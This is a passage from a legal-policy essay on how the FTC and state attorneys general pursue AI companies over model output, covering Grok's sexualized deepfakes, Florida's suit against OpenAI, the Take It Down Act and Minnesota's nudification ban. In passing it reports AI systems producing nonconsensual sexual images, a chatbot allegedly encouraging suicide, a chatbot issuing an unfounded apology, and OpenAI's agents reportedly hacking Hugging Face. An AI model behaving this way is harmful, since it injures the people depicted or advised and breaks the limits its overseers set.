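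The argument starts from the draft's claim that the way AI companies sell their products leads people to expect the best answer that technology and budgets allow. People act on that expectation, and Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC cites data showing they accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly steers its answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one, has therefore probably misled them about something that matters.

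The FTC would not excuse a company for steering its AI's answers to comply with a state law, according to an extract of the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) published by Compliance Alliance. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law and argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. A company could protect itself by clearly disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect.

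The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its co-authors object that there is no original, unsteered model to return to. After its initial training, a model behaves strangely, and developers have to make many choices before it can hold a conversation. They argue that if the FTC decides which of those choices distort the truth, it is judging viewpoints. A later commission could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science.

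The ACLU compares a developer's choices to the moderation policies that the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It also says the FTC has confused speech with conduct. A state may forbid employers to discriminate when they use AI to reject job applicants. The FTC offers no evidence that consumers expect AI systems to break such laws.

TechFreedom's objection is about the limits of deception law. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) recalls that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced," because doing so would have required judging the news itself. Encyclopedias had also promised impartiality for generations without hearing from the FTC. The objection is persuasive for claims of balance, which nobody can measure, but much less so for a claim that a product is safe for children,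 which the FTC can test.

Not every commenter wanted the FTC to drop the proposal. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, thinks it addresses a real problem and says that several parts rest on established law while others depart from it. The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only explain how the agency interprets Section 5, and courts could disagree.

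### Whether a filter counts as steering

A filter for explicit images steers a model's output, so a company might complain that the FTC wants to punish it both for filtering and for not filtering. This complaint fails on the draft's own terms when the user didn't request explicit images, because blocking a nude serves the objective of a user who asked for a picture of a picnic.

In a passage of the draft quoted by the ACLU, the FTC also accepts that reasonable consumers would not expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. This allowance covers filters for obscenity and child sexual abuse material, but not filters for most adult nudity, which is protected.

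A conflict could arise when an adult asks for a lawful nude and the app quietly rewrites the prompt, then returns a clothed figure as though that were its best attempt. This is much like what the FTC describes. If the app instead refuses and gives the reason, the user can go elsewhere. The company can fix the problem with a short notice that it does not make nude images. A separate part of Section 230 may also help, because it protects services that restrict sexual material in good faith, but it would probably not excuse a false statement about what the filter does.

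A duty to filter is harder to reconcile with the critics' position than with the FTC's. The ACLU cites OpenAI's rule against producing erotica as an example of protected editorial judgment. If that is right, a rival's decision to allow erotica deserves the same protection, and the FTC could not simply order it to copy OpenAI. But a company whose model produces a nude image when a user asks for a picnic scene has usually made no such decision. OpenAI called these unrequested nude images a fault in DALL·E 3 and tried to remove them, which would make it awkward to argue later that they were expression it intended.

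## State attorneys general and their different tests

The FTC has been reluctant to sue companies over what their AI models produce, but state attorneys general have begun to do so under their own laws. Every state has a consumer protection act, and most of these acts resemble Section 5. But states disagree about what makes a practice unfair, and some have no general ban on unfair practices, so the same unwanted image can be unlawful in one state and lawful in another.

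### Four approaches to unfairness

Some states still use the factors from the FTC's 1964 cigarette rule. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a practice can be unfair if it meets one factor to a high degree or all three to a lesser degree. Strong evidence that a company acted unscrupulously can therefore make up for weak evidence of injury.

Iowa's statute, by contrast, defines an unfair practice by essentially the same three conditions as the federal test.

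Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the "unlawful" branch, a business practice that breaks almost any other law also violates section 17200, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove substantial injury. The "unfair" branch is less predictable because California courts have used three tests in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some ask whether it violates a policy found in existing legislation, and others apply the federal conditions. An appeals court applied the federal conditions when it rejected Gary Davis's complaint about late fees.

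Virginia and Oregon each ban a list of practices, most of them false or misleading statements. Virginia cited three items from its list when it sued Meta over its social media products, according to a court filing reproduced in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*. Two cover false claims about a product's features or quality, and the third covers any other deception. Virginia's list has no item for conduct that is merely unfair. Oregon's has one, but the attorney general can use it only after issuing a rule that names the conduct. Oregon also bans "unconscionable" tactics, such as knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance.

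### The same picture in Illinois and Virginia

Suppose an adult types "car accident" into an image generator and gets a picture of a woman in her underwear. The company had ignored repeated warnings about this prompt but had never promised that its product was safe. Under the federal test, the case would probably fail for lack of substantial injury.

In Illinois, the attorney general could argue that ignoring the warnings was unscrupulous, though the result is uncertain. The company would answer that the picture broke no law and that the user could have gone elsewhere. The second argument matters even under the older factors, since the customers in *Robinson* lost partly because they could have leased their cars from another company.

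Virginia's attorney general would have almost no case, because the company made no false statement. If the company had advertised the generator as safe for children, the attorney general would have a good case and wouldn't need to weigh injury against benefits.

| State | "Car accident" picture, no promise of safety | Same picture, advertised as safe for children | Fake nude of a real woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
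| Illinois | Possible, if the company ignored warnings | Strong, as deception | Strong, as an unfair practice |
| Iowa | Weak, because the injury is slight | Strong, as deception | Strong, if she suffered serious harm |
| California | Weak, unless the picture breaks another law | Strong, as a fraudulent practice | Strong, if making or sharing it breaks another law |
| Virginia | Almost none | Strong, as a listed misrepresentation | Depends on what the company promised |

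The Virginia approach gives companies an incentive to stop describing their products as safe, which lowers their legal risk without making any of their images safer.

### Letters to xAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the "unlawful" branch against xAI in January 2026, after Grok users posted many sexualized edits of real people on X. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists section 17200 alongside a civil statute on sexual deepfakes and criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images. Bonta told xAI to stop creating such pictures of real people without their consent or helping others create them, and gave the company five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

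Bonta's approach avoids much of the federal argument about injury because California's legislature has already decided that these images are wrong. The approach doesn't work against a picture of an imaginary woman beside a wrecked car. His letter was only an accusation, and in the same announcement he called the material "potentially illegal."

A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. According to North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), they asked how the company would:

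- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual sexual images;
- remove the ones it had already made;
- act against the users who had requested them;
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

The attorneys general who signed the letter wrote that Grok's ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug," according to an extract published by the Washington State Attorney General's Office. They didn't have to agree on a legal test to sign. Illinois and Virginia both signed, although their statutes would treat some of the same conduct differently.

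The request about editing came closest to specifying a design. According to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*, the attorneys general wanted users, at a minimum, to be able to stop the Grok account from altering their pictures at another person's request. That would give X users a real way to avoid the harm, but it would do little for a woman who has no account and whose photo somebody else has uploaded.

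### Baltimore's complaint

Baltimore sued xAI over deepfakes in March 2026. The city's lawyers told Insurance Journal (2026) that it was the largest city to have done so. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a city ordinance that copies its definitions from Maryland's consumer protection act. The complaint has a single count, which combines unfair, abusive and deceptive practices.

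In its deception claims, Baltimore argues that X and xAI themselves broke the rules they had set, because Grok made and posted the images. X's rules promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and allowed only consensual nudity, and xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people. Under the Maryland act, the city doesn't have to show that anyone was misled or harmed.

Maryland law directs courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 when deciding whether a practice is unfair. Baltimore quotes two of the FTC's old factors, injury and public policy, and also alleges substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. It argues that people can't protect themselves because Grok can make harmful pictures of them without their knowledge. The city doesn't discuss whether Grok's benefits outweigh the harm. If the judge applies the full federal test,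 Baltimore will have to address that question, and it would do best to define the practice as offering photo editing without adequate safeguards.

Baltimore also cites the topless video of Taylor Swift that The Verge's reporter got without asking for nudity. It faults the companies for not disclosing Grok's tendency to sexualize real people "with minimal prompting." As in *International Harvester*, the companies could correct that omission by adding a warning.

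Baltimore's complaint also tries to show that the companies encouraged the abuse. On December 31, 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, which Baltimore treats as advertising. Grok had made about 300,000 images in the previous nine days, and afterwards it made nearly 600,000 a day. The post may well have contributed to the increase, but X had given users the editing feature only two days earlier, so use would probably have risen anyway.

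Some of the city's evidence looks weak:

- Baltimore says that Grok made three million sexualized images in the eleven days after Musk's post, but the estimate covers a period that began two days before it.
- The city estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts. Its own figures for population and X users give about 173,000, and only if people in Baltimore use X as much as other Americans do.
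- It quotes detailed promises that Grok's "spicy" mode would not produce deepfakes, but the page it cites is not on xAI's main website. The city may have to prove that the company wrote them.
- It treats a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies. A related post, which Baltimore quotes in a footnote, ends with a count of its own characters, which suggests that the chatbot wrote it.

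The last problem, which is new, is whether a chatbot's apology counts as a statement by the company. A company is normally responsible for what its spokespeople say, but it could argue that its chatbot generated a plausible apology without any information about what its engineers did. That argument would be awkward for a company that advertises the same chatbot as truthful.

### Oregon and Virginia sue over Grok

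On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts against X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX Super Intelligence was the new name of xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

Oregon is suing under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the state accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks and acting unconscionably. The first two are forms of deception. The third could apply to the product itself, since it doesn't require a false statement. However, Oregon's examples of unconscionable tactics mostly involve customers pushed into bad bargains, and the people in Grok's pictures made no bargain.

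The state says Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and finished images, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the ways people got around its limits. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield said the companies had knowingly left out "obviously necessary safeguards."

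Oregon's figures are harder to interpret. xAI and X sent a national clearinghouse 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The increase fits the state's account, but a company also files more reports when it gets better at detecting abuse, and X's reports can include pictures that people upload as well as those Grok makes. Oregon's argument about the quality of xAI's reports is stronger, because investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onward.

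Virginia's case is about deception. Its central charge is that the companies violated the state's act by "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also says that X's January statements about new limits on editing photos of real people were false, because Grok's separate app and website could still edit them.

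Attorney General Jay Jones alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users. Elsewhere in the suit, he says they "declined to implement" them, which is a different accusation. Evidence that the companies removed a working filter would be much more damaging than evidence that they never added one. Jones does have the company's published instructions for Grok. In them, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage.

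Under Virginia's statute, these facts matter mainly as proof that the company's assurances were false. The statute also applies to consumer transactions, which explains why Jones describes the suit as seeking justice for Virginians with X accounts. Women whom Grok undressed in images are central to the public argument, but the legal claim may not cover those who never joined X, because they didn't rely on its promises.

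The company replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." It said it had acted promptly to tighten Grok's protections, and that its software screens every prompt and checks every image. This is a reasonable answer about users who searched for loopholes, but a poor one about a public feature that undressed women in response to "put her in a bikini," or a preset that added nudity to an innocent prompt. The statement is also a new promise about safety, which a state could cite in a later suit if the checks did not work.

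Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*), but what counts as one violation is open to argument. A single false statement might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, but if each misled account holder counted separately, a million of them would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. Both states also want the companies to give up any profit from the alleged violations and to stop committing them. The cases were less than two weeks old in early December, so no judge had yet ruled on them.

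### Florida's ten counts against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's text, using nearly every available legal theory. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the chatbot advised mass shooters, encouraged suicide and left teenagers dependent on it. The state brought claims only under Florida law and disclaimed any federal ones, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

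| Legal basis | Counts | Main allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfairness | 1 and 4 | Unsafe design, little testing and no proper age check; collecting data from children under 13 without parents' consent |
| Unconscionability | 2 | Users must accept terms that don't explain the product |
| Deception and fraud | 3 and 9 | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable when it knew otherwise |
| Negligence | 5 and 6 | Careless design and testing, in disregard of staff warnings |
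| Product liability | 7 and 8 | A defective design, and a failure to warn |
| Public nuisance | 10 | Harm to public health across the state |

Florida's courts have used both versions of the unfairness test. The state supreme court repeated the older factors in 2003, and an appeals court applied the three federal conditions in 2014. The attorney general's office quotes both versions and says OpenAI's conduct is unfair under both. It also lists nearly the same ten practices three times, calling them unfair, then immoral, then unconscionable. The repetition is sensible because a judge might choose any of the tests, but the office does little to explain why, for example, inadequate testing is immoral as well as unsafe.

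The deception claims vary in strength. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default," and a state can check that against what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a team of experts with doctorates is closer to ordinary boasting. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. OpenAI could answer that most users know they are typing to a machine.

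The product liability counts come closest to attacking unsafe outputs directly, and they don't require Florida to show that OpenAI broke a promise. Florida argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to bring up self-harm or violence on its own, and that OpenAI could have built a safer one. To assess the second argument, a court would consider whether leaving out a safeguard, such as a filter, was justified. Florida also claims that the chatbot's dangers outweigh all its benefits, which is far harder to believe than the narrower claim and would require a court to weigh everything that millions of people use it for.

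The state asks for an order requiring OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and to stop misstating or hiding ChatGPT's risks. Those terms are fairly clear. The state also wants a ban on all the practices it has listed, including offering ChatGPT without "adequate" age checks or safety testing. A judge who shared the Eleventh Circuit's concerns in *LabMD* would want to know what counts as adequate, but the complaint doesn't ask for a maximum failure rate or a named test.

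A claim under the same Florida act survived an early challenge in *Garcia*, but the case settled before the court decided whether a chatbot company had broken the act.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, and their main accusation is again deception. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

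### When a model's owner is sold

A state that wins safeguards from a company can lose them if the company fails. This became a practical concern in October 2026, when 40 attorneys general filed in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but not a government's action to enforce consumer protection or safety laws. A state can still ask for an injunction, though it can't simply collect a penalty ahead of other creditors. Federal law also requires a bankrupt company that stays in business to obey state law.

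The bankruptcy sale is the weak point because a judge can let the buyer take property free of many earlier claims. The buyer might then acquire a model and its users' conversations without the promises the old owner made about them. If the old owner had agreed in a settlement to check ages or filter sexual content, the buyer could argue that it never agreed to do so. The buyer would still have to follow state law, but the state might need to bring a new case after new injuries. The buyer might also take the model without the filter or the staff who ran it.

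Congress has dealt with a similar problem for personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling customers' information, the bankruptcy judge must review a sale that would break that policy, and an independent ombudsman can advise the judge. No such rule protects an age check or an output filter. States can ask the judge to make the safeguards a condition of the sale, but creditors may resist, because a buyer will probably pay less for a model with restrictions.

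The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as Florida's names Altman. Suing executives is only a partial remedy, because a founder may be able to pay damages after the company is gone but can't repair a model they no longer control.

### State experiments or one national rule

The best argument for leaving this to the states is that they are willing to act. FTC Chairman Ferguson has said that his agency should not become a general regulator of AI. The Office of the Attorney General of Virginia said in a December 2, 2026 statement, listed in its *Recent Press Releases*, that the Trump administration is gutting the federal consumer agencies and that Virginia "must step up to fill the void." Two days later, the office announced proposals for laws that would give it stronger powers to protect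 families online, which suggests that it finds its current powers too weak.

Supporters of state action also argue that states can try different rules and copy the one that works. This argument is less convincing for AI models than for something like speed limits, because a company usually offers the same model across the country. It may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would make it impossible to compare the effects of different rules. So far, states have experimented mainly with legal arguments.

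Companies complain about having to follow fifty different rules, and small ones have the most reason to, since they can't afford separate lawyers for each state. The rules conflict less over unrequested explicit images than over most things. No state requires a company to add nudity that a user didn't request, so a good output filter would help the company in every state. The differences cause more trouble for age checks and adult modes, where one state might require proof of identity that another limits for privacy reasons.

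State legislatures can also reduce the uncertainty. Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination rather than images, set out duties for developers and made each violation an unfair trade practice with a $20,000 penalty, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. Companies can read such a law in advance, which is fairer than learning what "unscrupulous" means from a complaint. Attorneys general can also clarify the rules by issuing guidance, but when the Oregon Department of Justice (2024) applied its act to AI, it mostly used familiar examples, such as fake reviews, invented celebrity endorsements and false "flash sales."

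Attorneys general have opposed national rules that would replace state law, but have supported national minimum standards for social media and games. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Letters* lists a November 2025 letter against a moratorium on state AI laws. The Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorney General Jones Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online* (2026) reports that 45 attorneys general asked Congress to set minimum safety standards for children while leaving states free to go further. They argued that their settlement with Meta, though significant, could not protect children consistently across the industry.

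That argument applies at least as well to image models. A settlement over Grok would bind only Musk's companies. A national minimum standard could require every company that offers an image generator to use the same method to measure how often harmless prompts return explicit images, and states could then set stricter limits or higher penalties. Companies would get less uniformity than they want, but attorneys general in states such as Virginia and Illinois could argue from the same facts.

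## What the FTC can order and what newer statutes add

The FTC usually can't seek a fine in a first unfairness case. It can make a company stop, but it has only narrow ways to make the company pay for harm already done. Virginia, by contrast, wants a court to fine the companies behind Grok up to $2,500 per violation. Newer federal and state laws on fake intimate images and chatbots penalize a first violation, though each covers only part of the problem.

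### Orders to stop, and the loss of refunds

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit held that these words do not cover a company that broke the law in the past and might do so again. X restricted Grok's photo editing about two weeks after launching it, so X could cite that ruling if the FTC sued over the original feature. The FTC could reply that the restrictions were incomplete, or use its administrative process, which also covers past conduct.

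The FTC used to win refunds under section 13(b) too, because judges thought that the power to issue an injunction implied the power to make a company give money back. A trial judge used that power to order Scott Tucker, whose companies had made payday loans on misleading terms, to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) allows only injunctions and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, with conditions. The FTC won its judgment of about $2 million against the operators of MyEx three years before *AMG*, and it could not win that money under section 13(b) today.

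Under section 19, if the company has not broken an FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative case and any appeal, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." This standard is a poor fit for unsafe outputs, since releasing an image generator without an output filter may be careless without being dishonest. The owner of an app that sells fake nudes of women without their consent would be much easier to call dishonest.

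Suppose an image generator has 100,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and runs for a year without an output filter. It makes a fake nude of a teacher, who loses her job when the image spreads. If the FTC wins an ordinary unfairness case, the company has to fix the product but keeps its $12 million in revenue. The teacher gets nothing from the FTC's case, and because only the FTC can enforce Section 5, she would need a claim under another law to sue the company herself.

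The FTC still collects large sums where Congress has passed a more specific law. In his March 2026 speech, Mufarrige cited $2.5 billion from Amazon in a case over online subscriptions, including more than $1.5 billion for consumers, and a $10 million penalty from Disney under children's privacy law. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia joined the agency's subscription case against Uber in an amended complaint that seeks civil penalties. But these laws do not cover the content of a model's output, so an AI company could owe more for hiding the terms of a subscription than for sending a child a sexual image.

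### When a company can be fined

A company that violates a final FTC order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply can count as a separate violation. The same maximum applies to a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 order. A first consent order covering an image generator would therefore be useful mainly because the company could owe civil penalties if it later violated the order.

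Some companies are already under FTC orders issued for other reasons. In 2022 Twitter, now X, accepted an order requiring it to conduct a privacy review before launching new features that use people's private information. If X skipped that review before it let Grok edit users' photos, the FTC might be able to obtain penalties faster under the order than under unfairness law. X could respond that photos people post publicly are not private information. The FTC has not publicly accused X of violating the order.

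The FTC could also make a rule requiring image generators to check their finished images. It could then seek penalties for a first knowing violation and obtain refunds without proving dishonesty. But a 1975 law makes such rules slow to write. The FTC must publish an early notice, show that the practice is prevalent, analyze the costs and benefits of its proposal, and offer a hearing at which people can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, found in 2015 that rules made this way had taken more than five years on average.

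The FTC can make rules faster when few people object. Its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took a little over two years. A rule on image models would probably attract more opposition, and a court can strike down a finished rule over a procedural mistake. The FTC began revising its subscription rule in 2019 and finished in 2024, but the Eighth Circuit threw out the new version in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required cost-benefit analysis. In March 2026 the FTC started again by asking for comments.

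Mufarrige says he supports narrow rules that rest on strong evidence and address a clearly defined market failure. The published evidence on unrequested explicit output is probably too thin to support such a rule, and developers would probably replace their current models before the FTC finished a rule about them.

### The complaint about Snap's My AI

The FTC has come close to a public case over a chatbot's harm to young people at least once. On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, it announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC normally has to offer the Justice Department any case in which it wants civil penalties. My AI is the chatbot in Snapchat, Snap's messaging app, which is popular with teenagers. The FTC said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to, and mentioned risks and harms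 to young users. It had opened the matter while checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 order.

Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment, and said he would explain further if the Justice Department filed it. Snap said that the complaint was inaccurate and that it identified no tangible harm.

Ferguson became chairman within days, and the Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint against Snap. The FTC never published the complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether it relied on unfairness, deception or the 2014 order, or which of My AI's replies it covered. It therefore offers almost no guidance on the law. The FTC has also canceled its order against Rytr, so it apparently has no order in force that treats a generative model's output as unfair. Utah sued Snap in June 2025 under the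 state's own consumer protection law, partly over My AI.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's current investigation began in the summer of 2026. On September 30, a senior official described it as industry-wide, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The official said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies even before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the attack made the matter more urgent. The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a research group that has investigated such incidents for both companies.

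On October 14 the FTC sent each company a document demand more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

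The FTC has confirmed that it is looking for possible consumer protection violations but, as CBS News reported, declined to comment further. The documents it requested offer some clues. Marketing materials would help it prove deception, and records of safeguards would help it bring an unfairness case like those over data security. But agencies often ask for more than they end up using, and the FTC has not publicly identified:

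- the practice it suspects is unlawful;
- the consumers it thinks the companies injured, which matters because the immediate victim of the Hugging Face attack was another company;
- whether it is interested in sexual images at all.

Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Companies selling shares have to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC intends.

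### How long a reading of "unfair" lasts

Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. That role would have been unusual for the head of an agency that Congress designed to be independent. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire FTC commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the six-to-three decision overruled the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*.

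The case arose in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who had championed model deletion. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the administration told her only that her service did not fit its priorities. Before the ruling, a new president could choose the FTC's chair immediately but often had to wait for commissioners' terms to end to gain a majority. Now a president can replace the whole commission in a day, or fire a commissioner over a single case.

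Future commissioners can't undo the interpretation of "unfair" in *Neovi*, because a court decided the case. They can drop a policy statement or a theory in a complaint whenever they like, and can cancel a consent order almost as easily if the company agrees, as Rytr did. A company also can't treat the current commission's leniency as permanent, since the next one could sue over a practice that is still going on.

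The FTC's views also change for reasons other than the ruling. Its approach to unfairness shifted under President Reagan, when commissioners still had job protection. An official can also change course without being replaced. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, contrasts Ferguson's earlier calls for regulatory humility with his proposal to police undisclosed steering of chatbots. Supporters of presidential control would add that voters can at least hold a president responsible for what the agency does.

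### The Take It Down Act, step by step

Congress took nonconsensual intimate images out of this dispute with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately and cover both real and AI-generated images.

It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish a fake intimate image of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent if the image is not a matter of public concern, the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the publisher intended or caused harm to the person. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors, the law instead requires an intent such as humiliation or sexual gratification, and the maximum is three years. Psychological harm to an adult victim is enough,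 so prosecutors avoid much of the argument over emotional injury that the FTC would face under Section 5.

The law covers a fake image only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct and a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Many of the Grok edits that put women in bikinis would not qualify. The law punishes publishing an image and certain threats to publish one, but not making an image and keeping it. A company whose software posts images automatically, as Grok did, would probably argue that nobody at the company knew about the particular image.

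The duties on platforms took effect a year later, on May 19, 2026. They work like this:

1. The platform must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images published without their consent.
2. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states that she did not consent, and includes contact details.
3. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
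4. If it fails, she can report it on a website that the FTC (2026) launched when enforcement began.
5. The FTC can treat the failure as a breach of one of its rules and seek up to $53,088 per violation.

The fifth step lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which it can't do in an ordinary first unfairness case. If a platform knowingly ignored 100 valid requests and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. The duties apply to most services that host users' posts and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images.

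### Removal without prevention

The day after enforcement began, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC objected that they had no process for requesting removal. A company could meet that objection by adding a request form while continuing to generate the images. In its letters, the FTC also reminded the companies that Section 5 still applied, but it described potential violations of only the new law.

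Some of these tools may also not be covered platforms. A site with a public gallery probably is one, but an app that gives each picture only to the user who requested it could argue that it publishes nothing and has nothing to remove.

In January 2026, NCOSE (2026), a campaign group against sexual exploitation, urged federal agencies to investigate X. It argued that X might have violated the Act by "continuing to generate" intimate images of people without their consent. The argument is weak under the Act's platform duties, which were not yet in force and only require platforms to remove images. A prosecutor could still ask whether X knowingly published the images.

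Prosecutors seem to have acted more forcefully than the FTC so far. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* calls these the first domain seizures under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the Act by early December 2026, though in September it was still asking people to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline.

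The Act helps only one of the three groups whom explicit output can hurt, and some state laws go further:

| Who is harmed | What the Take It Down Act does | State law that goes further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An adult who gets a sexual image they did not request | Nothing, if the image shows no real person | None aimed at this problem |
| A real person shown in a fake nude | Punishes publication and requires removal on request | Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, now on hold |
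| A minor who receives sexual content | Nothing, if the content shows no real person | California's law on companion chatbots |

### Minnesota's ban on the tool itself

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* aims to stop fake nudes before anyone can share them. It bars anyone who owns or controls an app, website or program from letting people use it to make realistic nudes of identifiable individuals. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish. The teacher in the earlier example could therefore recover money that the FTC could not get for her.

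Minnesota's law does not require proof that the company meant to produce a nude or that the user asked for one. It could apply when a woman uploads her photo for a business portrait and gets back a nude version. Because the law bans letting people download software that makes such images, it might also reach the publisher of an open-weight model, who is hard to hold responsible under Section 5. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, so it could cover some bikini edits that the federal Act leaves out.

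This breadth is also the law's main weakness. The law exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, which presumably protects ordinary photo editors, but it has no exception for consent, so an adult could not use an AI app to make a realistic nude from their own photo. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls the law badly drafted. He points out that when Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's earlier law on sharing intimate images, it relied heavily on that law's requirements about consent and intent. An exception for people who consent to the edit would answer part of his objection, but companies would then need a way to verify consent.

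xAI told the Eighth Circuit, which has put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold, that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company has also begun suing users it accuses of evading those protections. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*, so Minnesota's wording is not the only model for regulating nudification.

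### Chatbots and minors

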